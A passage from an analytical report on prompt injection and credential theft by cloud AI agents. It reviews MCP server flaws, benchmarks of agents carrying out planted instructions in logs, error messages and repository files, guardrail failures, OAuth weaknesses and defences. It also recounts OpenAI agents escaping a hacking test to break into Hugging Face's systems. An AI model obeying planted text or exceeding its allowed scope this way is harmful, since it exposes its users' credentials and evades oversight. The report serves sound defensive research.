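Google added lists of allowed and forbidden address ranges, and the Toolbox no longer starts with an unsafe base address. Mohiuddin praised the fix and said most MCP servers have nothing like it. MITRE's record shows no known attacks.

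Another flaw in the Toolbox exposed a credential more directly. One of its tools fetches medical records in pages and accepts the address of the next page as input. OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026) reports that the tool attached its access token to the request whatever the address was. An attacker who supplied the address, either in a tool call or through the data being fetched, would receive the token. Depending on the configuration, the token belonged to the user or to the server's own service account, which might have access to other Google Cloud services. OSV rates the flaw's severity at 8.4.

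AWS made the same mistake as Microsoft did in CVE-2026-26118. *CVE-2026-15643* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes an AWS server for medical records that could send temporary AWS credentials to an attacker's address, again while fetching the next page of results.

### Is protocol pivoting a new attack?

Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec, who has also studied attacks on MCP, thinks protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. The attack does start that way, with an agent reading planted text and treating it as an instruction. The receiving agent then does much the same with the text it gets. A model that ignored planted instructions would stop the attack at either point.

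The second agent accepts the task because of who sent it, even if it would have refused the same task from the attacker. The term "prompt injection" doesn't explain this failure of authorization. A company can correct it without improving either model by having the second agent check who made the original request and what that person is allowed to do. Mohiuddin's term draws attention to this handoff, where each protocol's own checks may not apply. The Agentic AI Foundation reports a similar concern from Arushi Garg of Adobe and MV Shiva of Google, who pointed to a blind spot between A2A and MCP.

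The idea is older than the name. Hardy's compiler was already a deputy that used its own authority for someone else, and Maloyan and Namiot had described how trust spreads between MCP servers on one agent. The new name is also too broad to help an engineer decide what to repair. It covers Google's redirect flaw, yet the flaw's official description mentions no second agent, and the repair was a type of address check that web developers have used for years. That check would make a company safer from forged requests, but its agents could still accept an outsider's task from any other agent that forwarded it.

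## Controlled experiments: how often agents carry out injected instructions

In a controlled experiment, researchers repeat attacks under fixed conditions and count the successes. Such experiments are the best source for the probability that an agent follows planted text at all. Case reports can't provide this probability, and the ticket-agent example used an invented number for it. Published figures range from 0% to more than 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers tested and how they counted successes.

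### How such an experiment works

The researcher gives an agent an ordinary task, such as finding out why a service failed, and plants an instruction in something the agent must read to do the task. The agent also gets tools it could use to carry out the instruction. Before the runs begin, the researcher defines what counts as a successful attack. The attack success rate is the share of runs that meet this definition.

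The definition of success can greatly change the measured success rate. Suppose the planted text tells an agent to send a key to an outside server, and the agent agrees in all three runs. In the first run it never makes the call, in the second the network blocks the call, and in the third the key arrives. Counting agreements gives three successes, counting tool calls gives two, and counting keys that reach the server gives one.

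*Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of poisoned code repositories, counts an attack as successful only if a test server receives a planted secret. It separately records whether the agent warned the user, because an agent can leak a secret and give a warning in the same run. Two reasonable tests can give different success rates for the same runs. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, a language model judge counted 19.6% of runs as successful attacks, while a rule-based check counted 15.4%.

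Researchers also need benign controls, which are runs with similar content but no injection. Some agents take dangerous actions even when there is no attacker, and without controls, researchers would attribute those actions to the injection too.

### LogJack: planted text in cloud logs

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested an agent that reads cloud logs to diagnose a fault and can run commands to repair it, a setup very close to the checkout example. Shah works at Amazon but did the study independently.

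The benchmark has 42 texts, which Shah calls payloads, stored as real AWS resources and surrounded by realistic content. They take the form of application logs, error reports in AWS's settings store, build output, account activity records, and logs from Lambda, AWS's service for running code on demand. Ten are benign controls that describe errors or past repairs. The other 32 contain attacks meant to widen a role's permissions, steal data, change settings, create resources or run the attacker's code.

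The agent could read these resources, but the harness intercepted its commands and ran none of them. Shah tested eight models under three system prompts, with five runs per text. One prompt allowed the agent to investigate and fix issues, another added that it must not execute fixes, and the third required it to execute any fix directly. Shah counted a run as a hijack only if the agent's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word.

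The table gives the results for the prompt that allowed fixes, except in the column for the prompt that forbade them.

| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued it when forbidden to fix anything | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command on benign content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
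| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 15.6% of attack runs but also in 18% of benign control runs, so only its 8.8% of exact matches is evidence that the injections worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command, yet it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of attack runs and in none of the benign ones. The planted text apparently changed the model's behavior without making it do what the attacker wanted. Shah identified dangerous commands with unvalidated text patterns, so small differences between these columns don't mean much.

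Forbidding agents to make fixes cut the rate at which they carried out injected instructions to almost zero for every model except Llama. This is an easy way to protect an agent that only diagnoses faults, but it doesn't help a company that bought the agent to repair them.

The way an injection was disguised also affected whether agents followed it. GPT-4o resisted one crude injection in all five runs, but it followed another every time when that injection cited an invented company procedure. Devstral justified one planted command on the grounds that the logs documented the resolution. An agent with this job searches the logs for a fix, so an attacker can present a planted command as one.

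### Recognising an attack and still running part of it

In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a payload as suspicious and removed an address that data would have been sent to. It then issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a production setting. Shah calls this "sanitize and execute". Shah counts a run as a hijack only if the command exactly matches the planted one, so this kind of run doesn't count, even though the attacker would have got part of what they wanted.

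As in Okta's tests, recognising the danger didn't always stop the agents. Claude Sonnet flagged an injection in 115 of its 160 attack runs and Claude Opus in 128, but both still issued some dangerous commands.

### The cloud providers' guardrails

Cloud providers sell guardrails, which are separate classifiers that scan text entering or leaving a model. Shah ran the 32 attacks through several guardrails. Microsoft's Prompt Shield detected one, the most obviously worded, and Google's Model Armor detected none. An open-source classifier from the company ProtectAI detected one and also flagged a benign control.

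The guardrail in Amazon Bedrock, AWS's platform for models, does not inspect tool results, so it never examined the attacks in the logs. Shah's summary lists AWS among the guardrails that largely failed. That is a little misleading about the classifier, which had no chance to detect these attacks, but a customer who expected protection would be unprotected either way.

All the guardrails detected the same attacks when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log. According to Shah, timestamps, service names and error traces make a classifier expect ordinary operational text. This is plausible, but any long text might dilute the injection, and the test doesn't separate the two explanations. Google replied that its reward programme didn't cover bypasses of safety guardrails.

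### GrantBox: real tool servers

LogJack's harness accepted any command the agent wrote. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead connected agents to ten existing MCP servers with 122 tools, in a test environment called GrantBox. The servers include two for managing Alibaba Cloud, one for email and one for local files.

A language model wrote 100 benign requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious ones. It then added a plausible reason to each malicious request. For every benign request, Zhang and colleagues injected five randomly chosen malicious ones during the task, which gave 500 cases per model in each of two modes. In ReAct mode, the agent chooses each tool call after reading the result of the last one, while in plan-and-execute mode it first writes a complete plan.

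| Model | Attack success rate, ReAct | Attack success rate, plan-and-execute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

Planning mode reduced the rate at which three models carried out injected instructions by 9 to 20 percentage points. It probably helps because the agent has already decided on its steps when it reads the planted text. DeepSeek's rate rose by two points, or ten cases out of 500, which could easily be chance. Agents in planning mode were also more likely to ask for confirmation before destroying data or disrupting infrastructure, but GPT-5 still carried out 68% of the attacks that disrupted infrastructure.

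These attacks are misuse in place. Their success rates are hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues don't say how they judged success or how often the same harmful actions occurred without an injection. They also tested no defences. They suggest that more capable models are easier to manipulate, but the evidence is weak because they compared only four models, which had similar rates.

### When Context Gets Root: six coding agents

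Commercial coding agents did much better against known attacks. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them with 13 attack objectives, such as stealing a service's API key, deleting a database or installing a login key for the attacker. The user asked the agent to set up a simple to-do application from a repository the attacker controlled. A file in the repository contained an instruction to run a malicious script, whose purpose was plain to any model that read it.

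As a baseline, He and colleagues used three published injection methods and allowed ten attempts with each, presumably for every objective. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, Codex with GPT-5.5 and the coding agent Kimi achieved none of the attacker's 13 objectives. Qwen Code and OpenCode each achieved one with the most effective method. Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview achieved seven with that method and three or four with the others. Each harness ran with a different model, so this comparison can't show whether Google's harness or its model caused the higher count.

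An attack designed by He and colleagues makes a harness present the attacker's text to a model as though it came from the user. It achieved all 13 objectives on all six agents. It also did so on the three that offer automatic permission review, in which a second model checks each action before it runs. The baseline attacks had failed completely there.

When no permission review was active, Codex achieved all 13 objectives on the first attempt. Claude Code also achieved all 13, but it needed about three attempts per objective, a success rate of 31.7% per attempt. That rate matters most when an attacker can try only once. If the attacker can submit a ticket every day, the 13 out of 13 result is more relevant.

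### What zero successes can rule out

A result of 0 out of 13 does not establish immunity, because the sample is small. If every trial is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all 13 fail is (1 − *p*)¹³, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.21. The result therefore rules out only success rates above about 21% at the usual 95% level (one-sided).

Ten attempts per objective strengthen the baseline result somewhat. If He and colleagues made all 130 attempts with a given method and the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate of a single attempt would be 2.3%. But a model that refuses a text once will often refuse it again, so ten similarly worded attempts provide less evidence than ten different attacks would. The researchers also chose the 13 objectives as examples rather than randomly sampling what attackers want.

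LogJack has the same problem on a larger scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the injected instructions in none of 160 runs, and Shah reports an upper limit of 2.3% for the true rate, from a two-sided 95% interval. That calculation treats the runs as independent, but they came from only 32 texts, and GPT-4o's results on the crude and disguised injections suggest that repeated runs of one text tend to give the same result. If they always did, the sample would effectively be 32 observations, and the upper limit would rise to about 11%. GrantBox's 500 cases per model and mode likewise came from only 50 malicious requests.

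Repeating a test with the same injected text gives a better estimate of how often agents follow that text. It doesn't show how often they would follow untested texts, and an attacker can write a new one.

Studies with small samples can also appear to disagree by chance. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), standard injections succeeded in 16.7% of cases on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.3% on Codex with GPT-5.4. If Claude Code's true rate were 16.7%, 13 independent trials would all fail about 9% of the time. The repeated attempts make chance a less convincing explanation, but He and colleagues also used newer models.

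### Why the rates differ

Where an agent finds an injected instruction can matter more than the instruction's content. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a debugging task involving a service that someone else controlled. They put the same malicious text in a document, a log, or the error message that the service returned to the agent's request. They ran each model 45 times per placement.

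| Model | Document | Log | Error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.9% | 35.6% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.2% | 57.8% | 97.8% |

An agent has just asked for the error message and needs it to continue, so the instructions in it probably look like the next step of the repair. A company that tests its agent only with poisoned documents could therefore badly underestimate the risk from live services.

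How much an agent trusts a text also depends on the harness. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) attacked real GitHub build pipelines in temporary repositories with working tokens. They put the same instructions either in a pull request's description or in a project guidance file, which the harness loads as if the repository's owner had written it. In 10 of 14 comparisons, the guidance file worked where the description failed. They also tried two attacks on Claude Code on other platforms, one to steal a token and one to manipulate the review. Using a pull request description to steal the token failed in all five runs on GitHub and all five on GitLab, but succeeded in all five on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code.

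Commercial harnesses gave some protection in Fu and colleagues' tests. With the same model, the attack success rate fell from 84.7% in a simple research harness to 61.3% in Codex, and from 98.0% to 58.7% in Claude Code. The commercial agents almost completely blocked three of the ten attacks, but milder wording raised the success rates of those three to between 33% and 73%, so part of the protection was evidently a reaction to suspicious words.

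Newer models generally resist injected instructions better, with exceptions. In Isbarov and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out both attacks in guidance files, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 carried out neither. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview still carried out both. A model's resistance also depends heavily on the setup. GPT-5 carried out 90% of the attacks in GrantBox's ReAct mode, but resisted both of the attacks that Isbarov and colleagues placed in pull request descriptions.

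The test environment also introduces errors. Isbarov and colleagues compared their live results on GitHub with those of three simulated benchmarks for 69 ways to attack a pipeline. Fourteen of the attacks worked on GitHub. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of agents with simulated tools, missed ten of these, and the other two benchmarks missed all 14. In some cases the model followed the injected instructions, but the simulated machine held no credential to steal. AgentDojo also predicted success for eight attacks that GitHub blocked. None of the three benchmarks was designed for build pipelines, so the errors mostly reflect their use for a new purpose rather than their quality.

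LogJack's results could be wrong in a similar way. Its harness intercepted commands before AWS could check them, so it counted as hijacks some commands that AWS would have denied to an agent with a narrow role.

### Results on current models

On newer models, success rates for familiar injections are often close to zero. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang et al., 2026) tested models available in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. It compared injected goals unrelated to the user's task with goals that slightly change the task. For example, a user asks for a recurring payment of 50, and the injection raises it to 51. In a more harmful case, the user wants to bookmark a code repository, and the injection asks the agent to delete it.

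The rates below are from AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. Each rate is the share of cases in which at least one of three injections worked.

| Model | Unrelated goal | Incorrect version of the task | Harmful goal related to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.1% | 32.0% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 16.5% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.0% | 16.8% | 4.0% |
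| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 35.3% | 11.8% |

Gong and colleagues counted a tool call as a success only if the agent used the right tool with the right key arguments, and they excluded behaviour that also occurred without an injection. They did not check whether the call had its intended effect. An incorrect action also isn't necessarily serious, so the last column is the better guide to security.

None of the tasks involves a cloud account, but the same pattern would be worrying there. If an engineer asks an agent to give a service permission to read a storage container, an attacker could plant text telling the agent to grant write permission too. The resulting call would look much like the one the engineer wanted. An agent's perfect score against requests to abandon its task is weak evidence that it would resist this kind of attack.

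Allowing three injections instead of one also raised the rates considerably. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate for incorrect versions of the task rose from 14.4% to 32.0%. Three independent injections would give about 37%, so each new wording gave the attacker a nearly independent chance.

Gong and colleagues fixed their injections in advance, whereas a determined attacker learns from failure. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a language model to write injections, rewarding those that worked against GPT-5.6 Terra. At the start of training against Terra, at least one of ten attempts worked in 6.1% of cases, and further training raised this to 45.0%. The trained attacker succeeded within ten attempts in only 7.3% of cases against GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had not practised on, although the rate on GitHub tasks was 16.7%. The researchers could not afford to train against Sol, so its resistance to an attacker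 with a larger budget is unknown.

### One step or a whole access chain

Most of these experiments measure only what the agent does in an attack. Shah ended each LogJack run at the first dangerous command, so the results can't show what the attacker would have reached. GrantBox's malicious requests could use tools from up to two servers, but Zhang and colleagues report a single rate for each type of attack and don't trace credentials from one system to the next.

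Fu and colleagues came closer with a three-stage attack. An attacker-controlled service had the agent collect information about its own machine, then about the internal network, and finally send out a credential. Each reply from the service depended on what the agent had done so far. Three models completed the whole sequence in all 15 runs, though the true rate could be as low as about 82%. But the credential was a test value sent to the researchers' own server, so it gave no access to any further system. Isbarov and colleagues extracted real tokens from real pipelines, but they also counted an attack as successful once the token appeared.

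One of He and colleagues' 13 objectives does require the agent to reach another system, by reading data from a remote machine and sending it to the attacker. A known injection achieved this on Qwen Code, and He and colleagues' own attack achieved it on every agent. However, the experiment tests only one decision by the model, which is whether to run the malicious script. Ordinary code carries out the remaining steps, which work whenever the machine has the necessary access.

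None of these studies measures a complete credential relay through cloud identities, from planted text to the use of a stolen token on another service. A researcher could build such a test fairly easily by recreating the ticket agent, vault, build pipeline and storage in a test account, then counting how often a planted ticket leads to access to the storage. Cloud permission checks return the same result every time if nothing changes, so the researcher could check those steps once and use nearly all the runs to test the model.

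## Observation of deployed systems: scans, surveys and incidents

Controlled experiments measure whether a model follows planted text. How much harm the model can then do depends on how the surrounding systems are set up, such as whether a tool server requires callers to log in and whether an agent's key works from anywhere. Researchers have studied these conditions by scanning the internet and analysing public code, and security companies have counted agents in their customers' accounts.

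### Open servers and weak logins

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the public internet for MCP servers. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines that index internet-connected machines, sent each one the protocol's opening message, and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. In a random sample of 100 of these, 99 were working MCP servers.

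Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55% offered their tools without requiring a login. Another 29% required a fixed token or API key. The remaining 30.45% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise a program to act on an account without giving it the password.

The 40% figure is probably less serious than it sounds. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, where anyone could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses. The study doesn't give the sample size, so we can't calculate how common such cases are.

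A scan of the public internet misses servers on internal networks, where prompt injection would be more useful to an outsider. These servers may well be less protected, since their owners expect only colleagues to connect.

The researchers then tested how well servers implement OAuth. A login takes four steps:

1. The agent's program registers with the server that handles logins and gives it a callback address.
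2. The user's browser opens a page where the user logs in and approves the access.
3. The login server sends a one-time code to the callback address.
4. The program exchanges the code for an access token and attaches the token to its tool calls.

Many MCP servers let programs register themselves, because registering every possible agent by hand would be impractical. Of the 119 servers in the final test, 114 accepted any callback address from anyone. An attacker can register their own address and send a victim a link to the genuine login page. If the victim approves, the server sends an authorization code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for a token to the victim's account. On 72 of the servers, the approval page didn't show where the code would go. 81 servers let a program skip or weaken a check called PKCE, which should make an intercepted code useless to anyone except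 the program that started the login.

All 119 servers had at least one flaw, but they are a small and unusual part of the original sample.

| Stage of selection | Servers left |
|---|---|
| Live MCP servers | 7,973 |
| Servers that use OAuth | 2,428 |
| Servers that advertise self-registration | 1,118 |
| After removing duplicates and servers that needed no login | 699 |
| Servers on which a full login test was possible | 119 |

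The study had to exclude 316 servers because of strict company access controls, and those servers are probably among the better protected. The final sample contains only servers with self-registration, so the figure of 114 out of 119 doesn't apply to servers without it.

A 100% failure rate is not unusual for OAuth either. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier test of 100 general OAuth providers, 97 of which left at least one known threat open. In that test, attempts to weaken PKCE worked against 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the MCP servers. MCP servers look worse here, although the samples differ. Zhou and colleagues partly blame the protocol, which had no login requirements in November 2024 and changed its rules three times in 2025. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

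The individual findings are fairly reliable. The researchers checked the scanning tool's 379 alerts by hand and rejected 54, which leaves 325 flaws, although the counts by type add up to 335. They stopped before taking over anyone's account, so a "flaw" usually means that a server accepted a request it should have refused. Nine of the flaws have received CVE numbers.

The study also found that 81 of the 119 servers were authorised to use another service for the user, which adds a step to the access chain. For example, a server for the note-taking service Notion needs a Notion token. In one of the 81, which managed projects and database migrations, an attacker could change a return address hidden in the login link, and the server would then forward the victim's code to the attacker.

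### One caller's authorization, used by another

A login protects a server only if the server remembers which caller logged in. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, studied servers that don't, and named the problem caller identity confusion. Suppose two agents in an invented company share one tool server:

1. An administrator's agent asks the server for a list of the company's storage containers. The server has no cloud token yet, so it asks the administrator to sign in.
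2. The administrator signs in, and the server stores the resulting token.
3. An agent that sorts support tickets connects to the same server. Nobody has signed in for this agent.
4. A planted ticket gets it to request the contents of a private container.
5. The server checks whether it has a token. It does, so it skips the sign-in and sends the request to the cloud with the administrator's token.
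6. The cloud receives a valid token and returns the files.

The server in step 5 checks that a token exists but not whose it is. A developer can easily overlook this mistake because there is a check. The token never leaves the server, so this is misuse in place, with the authority of an administrator who may not know that the ticket agent exists. Huang and colleagues assume a simpler attacker, who runs the second agent and calls the server over the network.

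One study measured how common insecure MCP servers are by using a program to analyse the code of 6,137 servers from public collections. The program finds each tool, follows its code to any operation that runs a command, opens a file or uses the network, and looks along that path for a check that applies to the current caller. If a check's effect is unclear, the program starts the server and tries the tool. It classed 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as insecure.

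The study divides these into three patterns. Added up over its categories of server, the counts are:

| Pattern | Servers |
|---|---|
| No authorization check | 1,279 |
| One check, whose stored result applies to all later calls | 242 |
| Checks while running that rely on shared memory or cover only some calls | 1,639 |

The total exceeds 2,846, presumably because one server can have several tools with different patterns. The invented company's server belongs in the second or third row. The first row covers missing logins, so much of the headline figure has little to do with confusing one caller with another.

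The 46.4% share of servers rated insecure could be too low or too high. The breakdown lists only 2,554 secure servers, which leaves 737 of the 6,137 unexplained. If the program couldn't classify those, it rated 53% of the remaining servers insecure. However, the program missed 8 to 10% of authorization checks in a test on 100 projects, and a missed check can make a safe server look insecure.

A larger uncertainty is whether a second caller could reach these servers. The program ran networked servers and local ones through the same connection. A local server often takes calls only from the harness that started it, in which case there is no second caller. Public code also doesn't show how many companies use a server or what permissions they give it.

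Huang and colleagues came closer to measuring practical danger. They examined 87 popular open-source projects related to MCP and found eight (9%) in which an attacker could have run commands on the server remotely. That is far below 46%, but it counts only one severe outcome.

The study's most relevant example for cloud credentials is a server that reports on AWS spending. It signs in with AWS credentials once, when it starts, and uses them for every caller, so anyone who can call its tools can query the account's cloud usage. In the study's cloud and infrastructure category, 38 of about 70 servers were secure. This was the highest share of any category, but with so few servers it could be due to chance.

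Neither study measures prompt injection, which can succeed even when a server ties every token to the right caller, as it did in the Azure DevOps attack.

### Counts from companies that sell protection

Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* covers agents rather than tool servers. The company sells software that finds AI agents and manages their access. It takes its figures from its own customers' environments, but doesn't give the number of customers or agents, or the dates. Companies that buy such software may have more agents than others, or worry more about them.

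Agentic chatbots are chat assistants, such as custom versions of ChatGPT, that employees have connected to company data or services. Of the agentic chatbots observed, 65.4% had not been used since their creation but still had active access. Of the external actions that agentic chatbots could take, 51% used hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth.

The 65.4% figure is stronger evidence of neglect than of prompt injection risk. These chatbots act only when a person types a request, so an unused one won't read any planted text. Its forgotten key is still a risk because anyone who finds it can use it directly. Employees often try out a chatbot and abandon it, and a few customers with hundreds of abandoned experiments could account for much of the percentage.

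The 51% figure is more relevant to credential relay, because a hard-coded key usually works for anyone who copies it and doesn't expire within the hour. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Token Security's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, says that people hard-code keys because it is the fastest way to get a demonstration working, and that the business users who build these chatbots often don't know what OAuth is.

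Other counts suggest that fixed keys are common. In Zhou and colleagues' scan, 49% of the MCP servers that required a login used a fixed token or key. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* examines public descriptions of plugins that connect other companies' products to Microsoft Security Copilot. API keys made up 75% of the supported login methods, usernames with passwords 20% and OAuth 5%. However, a supported method isn't necessarily the one customers use.

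Production agents, which Token Security counts separately from chatbots, have the most cloud access. Engineers run them in cloud accounts, and they often start work when a ticket or an email arrives. Token Security reports that 81% of them run on frameworks the customer manages, such as LangChain on an ordinary cloud machine, which leaves at most 19% on platforms like AgentCore. Among organisations that had tried such platforms, only 21% of the agents on them were in production. Multiplying the two shares suggests that only about 4% of these customers' cloud agents were production agents on a provider's platform. This rough estimate implies that AgentCore's default role matters less for the average company than the roles that engineers write themselves. Token Security has published no figure for how broad those roles are.

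The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, announced that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents in their environments, based on a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals. Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Respondents can't count agents they don't know about, so their answers presumably reflect past discoveries or suspicions.

### Confirmed cases

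Mitiga reports one case, a poisoned job interview, in which planted text made an agent steal a cloud credential from a real victim. Outsiders can't verify it because Mitiga doesn't name the victim. Microsoft observed someone hiding instructions on GitHub, apparently to test which ones worked, but its report describes no resulting credential theft.

Several widely reported intrusions in 2026 involved both AI agents and cloud credentials, but none of those below counts as a case of a prompt-injected agent misusing credentials, because nobody had injected the agents. Among all these incidents, no such case has been confirmed by anyone other than the company that reported it.

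Headlines can give the wrong impression of an AI agent's role in an attack. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft* is about attackers who ran their own copies of an open-source tool on rented machines. They searched for passwords on servers they had already broken into, and used AWS credentials they had obtained elsewhere. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* describes an attacker who found AWS keys in a public storage bucket and, with help from language models, gained full control of the account in under ten minutes. The bucket held data for the victim's AI models, but no agent belonging to the victim was involved.

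A count of zero is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. Apelblat points out that a company's monitoring may record an agent's calls without the text that prompted them. Investigators would then see a valid identity performing permitted actions, and might blame the loss on a stolen key or a careless employee. Although his employer sells a remedy, the problem is real. When Help Net Security asked him for a realistic attack chain, he described a hypothetical one, in which a support ticket causes a second agent to reset the password of someone else's account.

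### Credentials in the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The incident shows what happened to real credentials once agents began to collect them, but it isn't evidence about prompt injection, because the agents were pursuing the goal of the test and nobody had planted instructions for them.

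According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents took roughly 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* reduces the successful path to twelve steps. In ten, the agents read something, and in the other two they used what they had read to create a new token. They read settings in a production container, a service account's token and the metadata service, which led to the identity of the underlying machine. Delinea sells access management and has a commercial reason to describe the incident this way, but its account follows the order in Hugging Face's timeline.

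As with the invented ticket agent, each credential gave access to the next system. Hugging Face, a technically capable company, had several of the preconditions. Code in one container could obtain the credentials of the whole machine. Token Security's *AI Agents on the Loose* (2026) reports that one credential, shared by several groups of machines, gave full administrator rights on them. Hugging Face has since closed both gaps.

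Some of the stolen credentials were of little use to the agents. According to Token Security, the agents had valid AWS keys for Hugging Face's cloud account but couldn't use them to change anything in it. Some database credentials were also rejected because they came from an unapproved source. A bearer token alone would have been accepted without that origin check, which stopped the relay at its last step. This account comes from a vendor and supports the case for its products. The AWS keys may also still have let the agents read data.

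*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations on its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still read one stored secret that contained 136 keys. The number of refusals is weak evidence of security against an attacker that makes thousands of attempts, because one unprotected secret can be enough.

Hugging Face revoked the credentials quickly. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked on 20 July for help revoking the credentials its investigators had found, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. OpenAI's investigators realised only then that the two companies were looking at the same incident.

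### Attackers who run their own agents

In November 2026, CJ Moses of Amazon reported on attackers using Artex, an open-source program in which AI agents probe computer systems for weaknesses. From 3 October to 5 November, the attackers' agents sent requests to Amazon's decoy servers, which posed as popular services for accessing language models. The requests included the agents' working memory, so Amazon could read the attackers' instructions and results.

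The attackers chose the targets and ran the agents themselves, and the victims' agents, if they had any, played no part. In the main campaign, the agents took API keys for language models from exposed AI applications, tested them and added the working ones to a shared pool. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the agents then used the stolen keys to pay for the model use needed to find more. The agents' records list hundreds of targets, but Amazon warns that the attackers didn't necessarily breach all of them.

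The agents preferred gateways, programs that hold a company's keys for several model providers, because one break-in could yield many keys. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* adds that they also tried to reach cloud metadata services through SSRF. Criminals are therefore using methods that don't require deceiving a model to look for the same credentials that an injected agent could hand over.

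The same article describes a case from the internet company Cloudflare that contrasts with the refused database credentials at Hugging Face. Attackers had a token from a compromised build pipeline, with no limits on where or how often it could be used. They used it to request about 400 copies of databases within an hour. Cloudflare didn't confirm whether the attackers received any data.

Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) describes one of Amazon's decoys, an MCP server with a tool that returned fake AWS credentials. An agent identified the tool in 348 milliseconds and tested the credentials within ten seconds. It then took 94 actions in under 13 minutes, mapping the fake account's storage and trying five ways to get data out. Amazon believes with moderate confidence that the agent was acting on its own.

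The decoys recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI tools in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third. The number of attackers may have grown much less, because automated attackers can make thousands of attempts with almost no effort. Half of the new AI decoys received their first attack within 107 minutes, so a company that puts a tool server online without a login has little time to add one.

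## Identity defences: limiting what a credential can do

Some defences still work after a model has followed planted text, because the cloud checks a request's permissions regardless of why the model made it. AWS tells developers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow. Administrators can therefore limit an attack by restricting what the agent's credentials permit, how long they last, where they work and whether the agent can read them.

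### A narrow role for each agent or tool

An administrator can give each agent its own role, with permission for only the actions and resources its job requires. In the ticket-agent example, the role would let the agent read only the password it needs instead of the whole vault. An attacker who planted a ticket could then not use the agent to get the secret that starts the build pipeline, however the ticket was worded. In AWS's guidance on agent permissions, agents at the lowest maturity level use shared keys and broad permissions, and at the next level each agent has a dedicated role.

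A dedicated role still covers every tool the agent has. AWS therefore also recommends giving each tool separate credentials and using session policies. A program can attach a session policy when it requests temporary credentials for a role, and those credentials then permit only what both the role and the policy allow. A log-search tool could get credentials that only read logs, even if the agent's role can also restart services. This works only if a component outside the agent's control requests the narrowed credentials. If the agent can run code on a machine with the full role, an attacker can use planted text to make it fetch the unrestricted credentials instead.

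Agents that manage permissions need a further limit, because they could create a role more powerful than their own. A permission boundary caps what a role can do, whatever its other policies grant. If the administrator lets the agent create only roles with this boundary, an injected agent can't create one that exceeds the cap.

AgentCore's default role, which gave one agent access to all the others, shows what can happen without such limits. But even an agent with a narrow role can misuse the access it has, and permitted actions can add up to serious harm. A support agent may need to read any customer's record, since any customer may write in, but that permission also lets it read every record, one at a time. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and named limits on what permitted actions can add up to as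 one of the main unsolved problems.

### Short lifetimes

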